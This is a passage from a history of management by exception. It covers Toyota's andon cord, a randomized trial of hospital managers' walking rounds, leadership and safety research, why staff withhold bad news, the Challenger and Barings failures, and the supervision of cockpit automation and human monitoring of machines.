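| When does a superior learn of it? | Days or weeks after the month ends | Within seconds |
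| What does it cost the person who raises it? | Almost nothing | A public admission that something is wrong |

The speed matters because the evidence is still there. The foreman in Harrison's account had to remember, weeks later, which order had given him trouble, but Crowder's team leader could look at the patch. The cord also lets the person at the machine object before the work goes further, whereas Taylor's gang bosses had to follow the planning room's instructions first and ask for changes later.

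The last row of the table is the weak point. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) points out that pulling the cord has immediate consequences for the worker, because a lamp lights up with the station's number and a supervisor walks over. If the worker says nothing, they go home at the same time, and the defect turns up later, somewhere else, without being linked to anyone. So a sensible worker will stay quiet unless supervisors treat a pull as useful, even when it turns out to be a false alarm.

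Toyota can tolerate many false alarms because each takes little time, but somebody must always be free to answer. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) reports about one team leader for every eight workers at Toyota's Takaoka plant. If each worker pulls the cord five times in an eight-hour shift and each pull takes the leader a minute, the leader spends 40 of the 480 minutes answering calls. By the span-of-control formula from the start of this history, one leader could serve 96 such workers, but that leader would be busy all the time, and almost every caller would wait too long and stop the line. With eight workers, the leader is already answering another call for only about 8% of pulls.

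Team leaders' spare time looks like waste, so managers are tempted to fill it. Takehiko Harada, who wrote about working under the Toyota engineer Taiichi Ohno, warned against giving team leaders routine production work when no lamp was lit. He wanted them to use quiet periods to find out why earlier calls had happened. Otherwise, the cord would only get each car past its immediate problem, and the same fault would return.

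### Why silence is suspicious

In 2007 the BBC's Steve Schifferes, in *The triumph of lean production*, reported that workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. A new plant should have more problems than an established one, so the Ford workers were almost certainly leaving problems unreported. The Georgetown figure is uncertain. A press report copied to a car forum, *Toyota, GM, and Ford differences*, gives 2,500 pulls a shift, which would be more than ten times as many a week, but either figure is far above Ford's.

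The same report puts stoppages at Georgetown at 6 to 8 minutes a shift, or under 2% of eight hours. It quotes the plant's manager, Gary Convis, as saying that at Toyota "it's a problem if you run (the line) at 100 percent". According to Michikazu Tanaka's recollections of Ohno in Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Birth of Lean* (2009), a worker exhausted by the work should stop the line because that drew attention to the problem, and keeping the line moving was not an end in itself.

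An empty exception report is ordinarily the best possible result, but a superior who knows how often people usually call for help can also treat too few calls as an exception. The team of eight workers above makes about 40 calls a shift. If the calls are independent, the standard deviation is roughly √40, or 6.3, and Shewhart's lower limit, three standard deviations below the average, is about 21. A shift with five calls is far below that limit, and somebody should find out whether the work has improved or people have stopped calling. Setting a target for the number of calls would be a mistake, because workers could meet it with trivial ones.

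Ford had made a serious attempt to use the stop cord at Dearborn. According to Liker, it had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created team leaders to answer the cord. Then Ford's finance staff told the plant that they would compare it with a sister plant without team leaders, and that the role might be cut if it didn't prove its value. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Liker thinks the new approach would have worked with time, though he says he can't prove it. In *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Lean Blog was still asking readers what had happened since.

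### Watching work that is running normally

A worker can signal only what he recognizes as abnormal. If a job has always strained his back, he may not think of it as a problem. Ohno taught managers to find such problems by going to the *gemba*, the place where people do the work, and watching.

*Developing high-velocity Skills in others* (Spear, 2010) follows an experienced car executive, Bob Dallis, through his first months at Toyota. Dallis had already run large plants, but Toyota sent him to an engine plant in West Virginia to improve the work of a group of 19 people. He concentrated on the operators for six weeks and on the machines for another six. His mentor, Mike Takahashi, did not let him speculate about why machines failed. Dallis had to wait until one failed and investigate on the spot.

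After the first six weeks, the labor needed for each engine had fallen from 661 to 495 seconds, and the number of steps with the worst rating for physical strain from seven to one. Those seven steps had been part of the normal job, so a report of deviations from the usual time would not have listed them. But the machines' availability, the share of time they ran without delay, dropped from about 90% to 80%, because faults that had seemed unimportant now held people up. Dallis got it back to 90%, still short of Takahashi's target of 95%.

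Spear learned a similar lesson during his own six months at Toyota, when his boss asked him to find out what a supplier made. He came back with a list from the supplier's managers, then one from its invoices, and then one from records of what Toyota had paid for. Each time the boss told him he still didn't know. Finally he stood at the loading dock and copied the numbers stamped into the metal parts, which gave him a list quite different from the earlier ones.

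People can stage a visit just as they can adjust a figure. When a senior manager was due at Georgetown's paint shop, the staff chose their best car body, put it under bright lights and roped it off. Their Japanese adviser said the visitor would not want to see that one, then closed his eyes, turned around and pointed at another. The staff spent hours marking every flaw on it and working out the causes. Choosing a car at random gave the visitor a fair idea of ordinary work.

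Spear's examples come from a book that recommends these methods, and he chose them because they went well. They show how managers who go to see the work can find what a report leaves out, but not how often this happens.

### Walking around at Hewlett-Packard, and doubts about targets

American companies had their own version, management by walking around, in which managers make frequent informal visits to employees at work. It began at the electronics company Hewlett-Packard, and Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman made it famous in their 1982 bestseller *In Search of Excellence*. Hewlett-Packard credited its success with the practice to good listening and to a culture in which employees felt able to raise concerns. The five executives whom Mintzberg observed seldom made such visits.

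H. Thomas Johnson, the historian who had co-written *Relevance Lost*, drew a more radical conclusion in *Profit Beyond Measure* (2000), where he and Anders Broms argued that companies should stop driving their operations with financial targets. Like Deming, they called that practice "management by results". They preferred "management by means", in which managers look after the way people do the work and profit follows. Toyota's Georgetown plant was one of their main examples.

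Spear's account of Georgetown supports them only in part. Ken Kreafle, who ran the paint shop, agreed on targets for quality, productivity and lead time with the plant's president, Mr. Cho. At the end of the year most of his results were red or yellow, and he expected to lose his job. Cho told him the year had been a success because the shop had improved a lot and "I know what is going on in paint". Toyota did set targets there, though they measured the work and were not mainly financial. But Cho could interpret the bad results because he knew the shop.

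### A randomized test in hospitals

In the 2000s many American and British hospitals adopted management by walking around to improve patient safety, based on little evidence. One early study followed seven hospitals, and the two that kept up the visits for three years reported better attitudes to safety. Nobody reported the effect at the other five, which stopped the visits.

*The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) reports a much stronger test. Tucker and Singer drew 92 American hospitals at random, balanced by size and region, and then randomly chose 24 for an 18-month program that began in January 2005. The other 68 were controls. In each cycle, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief nursing officer, visited one work area for 30 minutes to two hours, each watching a different person or process. They also met a larger group of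 staff to hear safety concerns, and then decided with the area's manager and some of the staff what to do. After about three months, the managers began a new cycle in another area.

Twenty hospitals completed the program, and 48 control hospitals answered the final survey. The main comparison covered 56 work areas with the program and 138 without it, made up of operating and recovery rooms, intensive care units, emergency departments and ordinary wards. Nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas with the program and stayed at 3.8 in the others. After Tucker and Singer adjusted for starting scores and for differences such as hospital size, the program's effect was −0.17 points, with a margin of error from almost no effect to a loss of about a third of a point. Tucker told CBS News that she had expected the opposite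 (*The Dangerous Game Played by 'Walking Around' Managers*).

The managers and staff identified an average of 19 problems in each area, and the hospitals acted on 11. Many nurses had therefore told a senior manager about a problem and then seen nothing happen. One hospital's safety officer said that the program made people more aware of problems, and that this became "a bone of contention" when nobody solved them.

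The results varied widely. In the 24 areas that had rated their problems, nurses' scores rose more where easy problems made up a larger share of those solved. Solving the most serious problems made no detectable difference. In the 58 areas where Tucker and Singer tested the role of senior managers, results were also better when those managers took personal responsibility for getting problems solved.

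The paper's text seems to overstate both effects. It reports gains of 1.0 and 0.79 points for a typical difference between areas (one standard deviation), but its tables fit gains of about 0.27 and 0.18. The researchers also did not assign these conditions at random, so better-run areas may have done more of both.

Their interviews make the explanation plausible. In one ward, two nurses could not prepare medicines at the same time because the room was too small. The chief operating officer watched them struggle, and the hospital moved the work to a larger room. In one emergency department, the manager spent the whole meeting collecting priority scores for the problems, and the department solved none of them. In another, 13 of the 22 problems on the list were managers' audit items, such as staff not washing their hands. Those visits were more like inspections than attempts to learn about the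 work.

The experiment is strong evidence that visits alone do not fix the faults of remote management, but it has limits. Tucker and Singer measured nurses' opinions because the hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents. A nurse who has just discussed 19 problems may rate safety lower because she knows more about it. They also did not measure whether the managers came to understand the wards better, which is the main reason for going to see the work. Most areas had only one cycle, while Toyota's practice is continuous.

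Two smaller pieces of evidence support this. A study of one Veterans Affairs hospital, cited by Tucker and Singer, found that the safety climate worsened in two units with such a program and held steady or improved in two without. *Management, Supervision, and Healthcare* reports a randomized trial in 80 Nigerian public health facilities. Facilities that received improvement plans and nine months of support, with regular visits to check progress, adopted many more of the recommended practices in the short term. Those that received only general advice did not change. The visitors were consultants, not the facilities' own leaders.

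### What the visits cost

Four managers who each spend up to two hours in a ward use up to eight hours of senior time, not counting meetings. Norm Bafunno, a senior manager whom Spear followed at Toyota's Indiana plant, visited each improvement project about every two weeks. At one visit per working day, he could have followed about ten projects.

Watching people work takes more time as the group grows, while reading an exception report does not. Watching each person for half an hour a year takes 25 hours for 50 people and 500 hours for 1,000, a quarter of a working year. Toyota divides the observation among the levels of its hierarchy, with each level training and assisting the one below. With one team leader for every eight workers, a plant with 1,000 workers needs 125 team leaders, which is expensive for a company that adopted management by exception to reduce supervision.

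Sampling makes the task smaller, as with the randomly chosen car body, but a sample is only useful to someone who can judge it. Even the paint shop's own staff needed hours to find the flaws in a single car. Some work is also much harder to judge by watching. A visitor can see within minutes that a medication room is too small, but could sit next to an accountant all morning without noticing a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet.

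## 1970 to the 2020s: leaders who wait for problems and subordinates who do not report them

Toyota's workers keep pulling the cord because of how their team leaders respond. Researchers have mostly studied leaders and subordinates separately. Some measured how leaders look for problems, usually from subordinates' ratings, and others studied why subordinates don't report problems.

### Active and passive leaders

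In 1985 the American psychologist Bernard Bass contrasted "transformational" leaders, who inspire people to look beyond their own interests, with "transactional" leaders, who offer an exchange such as pay for good work. He classed management by exception as transactional, along with contingent reward, which means promising rewards for good performance.

Bass later split management by exception into active and passive forms. In *From Transactional to Transformational Leadership* (1990), an active leader watches for deviations from rules and standards and corrects them, while a passive leader intervenes only when standards are not met. In the workshop described at the start of this history, a superior who checks the grinding wheels every morning is active and one who waits until a customer returns a cracked plate is passive, though both could receive the same exception report.

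Bass compared the passive manager to someone who stands behind the last car of a moving train and says he now knows where it is going. He thought that relying heavily on this style would lead to mediocrity. Part of his evidence came from 228 employees of 58 managers at a large engineering firm. Among managers in the top quarter for transformational leadership, 75 to 82% had employees who said they frequently made an extra effort, compared with 22 to 24% in the bottom quarter. Scores for transactional leadership made less difference. But each quarter included only 14 or 15 managers, and the employees who reported their own effort also helped to rate the managers.

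### What the questionnaire measures

The ratings came from the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, which Bass and Avolio offer with a training program (*Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire*). Respondents rate how often a leader does certain things, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (frequently, if not always). Four statements cover the active form of management by exception, including one that the manager "focuses attention on irregularities, mistakes, exceptions, and deviations" from what he expects. A subordinate who answers 3, 2, 4 and 3 gives the manager an average score of 3.

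The score therefore measures how often a subordinate notices the manager looking for mistakes. A manager who quietly checks the records every day might score lower than one who complains loudly once a week.

It is also unclear how many distinct kinds of leadership the questionnaire measures. *Further Assessments of Conceptualization of Transactional and Transformational Leadership* tested the 1985 scheme on hospital nurses' answers and found some support for it. A simple division into active and passive leadership was also defensible, because scores for contingent reward and the transformational qualities rose and fell together. Bass (1999), in *Two Decades of Research and Development in Transformational Leadership*, grouped passive management by exception with "laissez-faire" leadership, in which the leader avoids acting, and accepted that the number of factors was an open question.

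### What the ratings predict

In 2004 Timothy Judge and Ronald Piccolo combined 626 correlations from 87 sources in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. The correlations measured how closely leadership scores were related to outcomes such as subordinates' satisfaction and motivation and the leader's effectiveness.

They corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement, because random error in a questionnaire makes a relationship look weaker than it is. The correction is

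corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

If the observed correlation is 0.12 and the reliabilities are 0.72 and 0.78, the corrected value is 0.12/0.75 = 0.16. Their overall results were:

| Leadership style | Corrected correlation | Share of variation in outcomes it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Transformational | 0.44 | 19% |
| Contingent reward | 0.39 | 15% |
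| Active management by exception | about 0.15 | 2% |
| Passive management by exception | about −0.18 | 3% |
| Laissez-faire | −0.37 | 14% |

On average, leaders who looked for deviations did slightly better than leaders who waited for them. But both styles were only weakly related to outcomes, and the relationships were inconsistent from one outcome to another. The figures do not show that active management by exception is a good way to lead in general.

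Much of this evidence has a serious weakness, because the same person often rated both the leader and the outcome. If a subordinate's general liking for the boss accounts for 40% of the variation in each rating, the two ratings will have a correlation of 0.4 even if the leader's behavior has no effect. Scores for transformational leadership and contingent reward had a correlation of 0.80, so subordinates may partly have been rating how much they liked their leader. Lowe, Kroeck and Sivasubramaniam (1996), in *Effectiveness Correlates of Transformational and Transactional Leadership*, had already found that the link between leadership and effectiveness was stronger when subordinates judged effectiveness than when the organization's own measures were used. Judge and Piccolo's result for transformational leadership held up in studies that used several sources or followed people over time, so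 shared ratings do not fully explain it.

As in the research on strict superiors and budgets, the direction of cause is also uncertain. If poor results make a superior watch people more closely, active monitoring will be correlated with poor results even if it improves them.

### Where mistakes are dangerous

When a leader on a construction site or in a hospital waits for a standard to fail, the failure may injure someone. Guediri, Clarke and O'Connor (2017), in *Contextualizing leadership*, tested whether the danger of the work changes which leadership style is associated with good performance. Active management by exception had a stronger link to safety participation (voluntary efforts such as helping colleagues work safely) where subordinates thought an accident was likely than where they thought it unlikely. Transformational leadership had weaker links in the dangerous settings.

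*A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with 104,364 people. Task-oriented leadership was the most important contributor to safety overall, and transformational leadership was not the largest contributor to any of the seven safety measures. Task-oriented leadership covers more than monitoring, so this result supports active management by exception only indirectly. According to Haskayne School of Business' *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022), passive leadership was associated with a weaker safety climate and more injuries. Lyubykh and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and of correlations inflated by measuring leadership and safety with the same method.

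Close monitoring can also go with worse safety. *Leading for Safety* (Mattson Molnar, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 269 employees of a Swedish paper mill and found that active management by exception was associated with fewer safety initiatives and more minor injuries. One question about initiative was how comfortable people would be stopping a colleague who might be doing something unsafe. The survey was done only once, so managers may have been watching more closely because people were getting hurt. But it is also plausible that employees whose boss mostly looks for mistakes become less willing to point out problems.

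A separate measure, called safety-specific leadership, had the strongest link to safety. It included whether supervisors talked with workers about safety during the job and praised them for following the rules. Supervisors who did these things were paying attention to normal work as well as to deviations.

The safety studies may conflict because following a rule and speaking up are different kinds of behavior. *Safety leadership*, a meta-analysis by Clarke (2012), found that the active transactional styles were directly linked to compliance with safety rules, but only weakly and indirectly to participation. Subordinates don't necessarily resent monitoring. *Exploring the role of managers in the development of a safety culture* found that caregivers at seven French healthcare facilities wanted their managers to monitor practices and set clear priorities, while the managers tended to react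 to risks after the event.

### Why people withhold bad news

Even an active leader cannot check everything and needs subordinates to report what they see. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people are reluctant to pass on bad news even when it isn't their fault. In their experiment, a student received a telephone message asking another participant to call home about good or bad news. Students generally passed on the request to call, but they were much more likely to mention that the news was good than that it was bad. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages".

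In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested one explanation for people's reluctance to give bad news. Participants had to tell another person whether that person had passed or failed a test. They took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when the other person could see them, but not when they were out of sight. This suggests that the reluctance has more to do with how messengers appear to others than with private discomfort.

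In both experiments the messengers were strangers to the recipients and had nothing to do with the news. In a company, the person who reports a problem may have caused it, and the recipient may decide whether to promote that person. William Read studied 52 pairs of superiors and subordinates at three large American companies in 1962. Subordinates who were more eager for promotion tended to communicate their problems less accurately, especially if they did not trust their superior.

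The losses compound as a message goes up a hierarchy. If four levels each withhold only a fifth of the bad news they receive, the person at the top hears 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of it.

In 2000, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed a theory of organizational silence to explain why employees throughout an organization withhold criticism. Their explanation begins with managers who dislike negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralize decisions, create few channels for criticism, and react badly to it. Employees compare their experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and new employees learn this from colleagues without testing it. The managers hear no criticism and take this as evidence that they were right.

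The theory fits what people say about their own jobs. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin reported that 85% of the 40 employees they interviewed had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of seeming negative or being labeled a troublemaker. Bass gave the more serious example of military officers who endanger their careers when they report a fellow officer's unethical conduct, as their code requires. Forty interviews cannot show how much information companies lose this way, and the people who stayed silent may have overestimated the danger.

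### Better hospital units with more reported errors

In a study of eight hospital units published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found more detected medication errors in units with better leadership and teamwork scores. She had expected those units to make fewer errors.

One possible explanation was that good units talked about their errors and bad units hid them. Edmondson sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey scores, and he ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. Nurses in the most open units said that mistakes were natural and that people should document them, while nurses in the least open units said that managers blamed people.

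Eight units are too few to settle the matter, and nobody knew the true number of errors. But the study shows how comparing wards by reported errors can rank them in the wrong order. For example, a ward that makes 20 errors a month and reports 90% of them records 18, while a ward that makes 40 and reports 20% records 8 and looks more than twice as safe.

People can also leave a problem unreported because they have already worked around it. Edmondson and Anita Tucker, who later led the hospital experiment on managers' visits, published a 2003 study based on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. They recorded 194 failures, most of them obstacles such as missing supplies rather than errors in treatment. The nurses nearly always found a way around the obstacle. They did something that might remove the cause, such as telling the person responsible, in only about 7% of cases. One nurse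 who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, which could leave that unit short.

It was sensible for each nurse not to report problems. Suppose that a missing item delays each of 20 nurses by five minutes per shift, and that reporting it takes one of them 15 minutes. If the report led to a fix, the ward would save 100 minutes per shift, but the nurse who wrote it would save only five. Managers also praised nurses who could cope alone. Management by exception is supposed to be efficient because managers leave capable people to solve their own problems, but this practice had taken managers away from the place where they might have noticed the problems.

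In Garicano's model of the span of control, the nurses would count as having solved these problems, so q would be high and the superior could take on more subordinates. The model has no term for a problem that comes back every day even though a worker solves it each time.

### Challenger: exceptions that became normal

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. Engineers had for years reported the fault that caused the accident, so silence cannot fully explain it. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. More damage occurred on later flights.

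The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the response the "normalization of deviance". Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, investigated each case of damage, calculated that the joint still had a safety margin, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. The next case seemed less alarming because it resembled one they had already accepted. This is close to the fourth rule in Deming's funnel experiment, in which the operator aims at the spot where the last marble landed. In 1985 Marshall imposed a formal constraint on further launches because of the seals, and then waived it for every flight up to the last.

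The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, rejected NASA's claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. NASA made the claim because gas had eroded a ring by only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman pointed out that the design allowed no erosion, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not evidence of safety.

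The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not flying below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous launch. Marshall's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The officials who gave NASA's final approval did not learn of the disagreement.

That evening's discussion also had the weakness of an exception report. According to the commission, managers compared the temperatures only of the flights with damaged O-rings. These ranged from 53 to 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included:

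| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That calculation makes the pattern look somewhat clearer than it was before the accident, which helped show where to draw the line in this table. Still, the 17 flights without damage provided the most useful evidence.

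Vaughan argued that the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that she attributed to culture what was an exercise of power, since managers had overruled engineers who told them not to launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation, and in his later memoir he also emphasized pressure and the concealment of the dispute. Vaughan explains well why the shuttle was still flying with those seals after four years. Her critics have the stronger case about the evening before the launch, when the engineers plainly did not regard the risk as normal.

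### Barings: good results that nobody questioned

The London bank Barings failed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million, well over the bank's capital. He hid his losses in an account numbered 88888. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled the trades, so he could report false profits. For 1994, his unit reported a profit of about £28 million from its main business while he was losing about £185 million.

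Leeson's false figures resembled those of the officers in Vietnam, but his superiors had an unusually good result in front of them. He was supposedly buying futures on Japanese shares on one exchange and selling the same contracts on another at a slightly higher price. This carries little risk, and competition normally keeps the profit small, so his reported profits were too high for the work he said he was doing. In 1993 the bank's chairman, Peter Baring, had told the Bank of England that it was not actually terribly difficult to make money in the securities business.

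Taylor wanted the manager's assistant to point out especially good results as well as bad ones. But Barings' executives had little incentive to look into Leeson's unusually good results, because the profits also supported their own bonuses.

The bank had other warnings. In the summer of 1994 its internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop controlling both trading and settlement, but he still controlled both when the bank collapsed. London also sent Singapore several hundred million pounds to support trades that were meant to carry almost no risk. A report limited to losses would have omitted these warnings. Comparing the profit with the cash it required would have raised questions even if no one suspected Leeson.

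### How to tell good work from silence

A department could submit a short exception report because it has few problems or because its staff are afraid to report them, so researchers look for evidence that does not depend on the department's willingness to report. Edmondson used an observer who did not know the results. Mattson Molnar and colleagues confidentially asked employees about both reported and unreported injuries, including near-injuries. Tucker and Edmondson observed the work.

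Two independent counts of the same events allow an estimate of the total, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose that reviewers read a sample of patients' records in two wards and compare the errors they find with those the staff reported:

| | North ward | South ward |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the staff reported | 12 | 32 |
| Errors the reviewers found | 30 | 20 |
| Errors on both lists | 6 | 16 |
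| Share of the reviewers' errors that staff had reported | 20% | 80% |
| Estimated total errors | 60 | 40 |

In North ward, the staff had reported 6 of the 30 errors the reviewers found, or 20%. If they report 20% of all errors, the 12 they reported came from a total of 60. South ward probably makes fewer errors, although it reports far more. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. If serious errors are more likely to appear on both, the true totals are higher than the estimates, and errors that leave no trace in the records will be missing from both.

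The ratio of minor to serious events is an easier way to detect underreporting. It is useful because people can hide a near miss more easily than a death. If two similar factories each have two serious injuries a year, and one reports 60 minor injuries while the other reports five, the second probably has a reporting problem. The counts have to be fairly large for this to work, since serious injuries are so rare that one year's count is mostly luck.

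When a new manager starts to welcome bad news, reported errors should rise at first even if the work is improving. A superior who takes the rise as a sign of worse work will teach people to stop reporting. Counting serious harm separately helps, because a rise in minor reports with no rise in serious harm suggests that people have become more open.

Managers need to check unusually good results against records that the subordinate does not control. In January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings with questions about account 88888, more than a month before the bank failed.

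## 1948 to the 2010s: supervising machines by exception in cockpits and control rooms

People sometimes hide problems to protect their careers. Machines have no such motive, but they report only what their designers built them to report. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot used more and more control force to keep the wings level. This made the growing problem look routine, and the crew could not easily see how close the autopilot was to its limit. When they switched it off, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered, according to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001).

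### Two ways to supervise a machine

Engineers began applying management by exception to machines in the mid-1970s. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace the idea to Taylor and point out that a computer could easily take over the job of the assistant who marked the exceptions.

Billings (1991), in the NASA memorandum *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, called for automation that cooperates with its human operators. Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, in which the automation may act only after the pilot approves, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. If a flight computer plans a descent to 10,000 feet while the pilot is busy with a radio call, the aircraft stays level under management by consent until the pilot presses a button, but starts descending under management by exception.

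Engineers often place these modes on Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale, which runs from a machine that offers no help to one that ignores its supervisor. At level 5 the machine acts only with the person's consent. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto an action, and at level 7 the machine acts and then informs the person.

"Exception" means something different in the cockpit. Taylor's manager received exceptions from his assistant, but a pilot may have to find them without help and object in time.

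Dekker and Woods studied how hard it is to manage by exception in air traffic control. Planners in the 1990s wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when necessary. The researchers taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of such a system and gave them incidents to resolve together, such as a communications failure or a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers found it hard to justify intervening early, since it would reduce the traffic the airspace could carry and add to their own work. If they waited, they had to take over while the situation was deteriorating. Having a computer flag exceptions did not solve the problem, because it typically flagged them too early or too late.

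Dekker and Woods explain the difficulty by distinguishing an anomaly, a departure from what people expect, from an exception, a judgment that whoever is in charge is not handling the anomaly. Two aircraft on converging courses are an anomaly, but if both crews have seen the danger and are turning away, the controller has no reason to act. A computer can measure the distance between the aircraft much more easily than it can judge whether the crews will cope. Because the system did not exist yet and the researchers chose difficult incidents, the study shows why intervention is hard but not how often it would go wrong.

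### Approving an action without noticing the conflict

In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. But their preferences shifted toward management by exception when they imagined high time pressure, a high workload or a less critical task. About 78% said that automation had surprised them at some point.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, followed their survey with a test of whether consent gives pilots the control they want. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction included incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and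 so let the action go ahead. They did worst when the automation had misapplied the instruction, and they were most likely to miss the conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

On the 757, for example, the flight computer deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot enters a different landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. The pilot has approved the change of runway and has no reason to look for a deletion he does not expect.

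In Olson's 1999 simulator research, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In another version, the automation loaded the instructions itself, and pilots became less aware of their own altitude. Some did not notice that an instruction to "descend" gave an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was working correctly. Research cited by Olson found that crews with a second pilot caught relatively few additional errors, because both pilots understood the situation in the same way.

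Management by consent sets the threshold for an exception at zero, since every proposed action goes to the superior. These pilots still missed exceptions. They may have been more suspicious than on an ordinary flight, where nearly every proposal is sound, because every descent in the experiment contained a conflict. The experiment had no group working by exception, so it cannot show that consent is worse.

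Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two modes directly in 2002. Twelve participants searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones, using manual control, consent and exception. Half the participants had a decision aid that was always correct and half had one that was correct 95% of the time, and the researchers did not tell them which. Consent had some clear performance advantages over the other two modes. Its effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the quality of the aid.

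The sample of twelve people and the group of four drones are both small. If each drone needs 15 approvals an hour, four drones need one a minute. Forty would need one every six seconds, which would leave the operator time for little more than pressing the button.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Management by exception relieves the operator of those approvals but requires him to watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this task for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals. In experiments published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a clock face in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter watches, breaks, and feedback on their results all helped.

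Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues tested people who had to monitor automation while doing other work. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults flew a simple simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated aid monitored four gauges. The gauges showed 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. The aid detected and corrected most of them, and the participant had to catch the rest.

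For some participants the aid's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, participants with the changing aid detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while the detection rate of those with the constant aid stayed low. Surprisingly, it made no difference whether the constant aid was good or poor, so the advantage of the changing aid did not come from giving people more failures to find.

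Suppose a person catches 30% of what the better aid misses. Together they catch

0.875 + 0.125 × 0.30 = 91.25%

of the malfunctions. A person who catches 80% of what the poorer aid misses reaches the same total, 0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.80. Inattention can therefore cancel the whole benefit of a much better machine.

The researchers called this complacency, but the instructions partly excused the participants. They were told to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, though they also had to catch whatever the aid missed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people and found that the gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the aid's reliability was constant. The gap was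 therefore caused by constant reliability combined with competing work, which are the usual conditions for anyone who has delegated a task to save time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Experiments of this kind test whether a person notices a failure. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens next. She argued that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator leaves him the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually the hard ones, and the operator now gets almost no practice at them.

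An experienced operator changes the level of an industrial process smoothly, in as few actions as possible, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, yet he has to take over when something is wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran processes by hand often came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but somebody who takes over during an emergency does not have that time.

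Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have these skills. In terms of the span-of-control formula, h, the time a superior needs for each referred problem, rises as the machine improves. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

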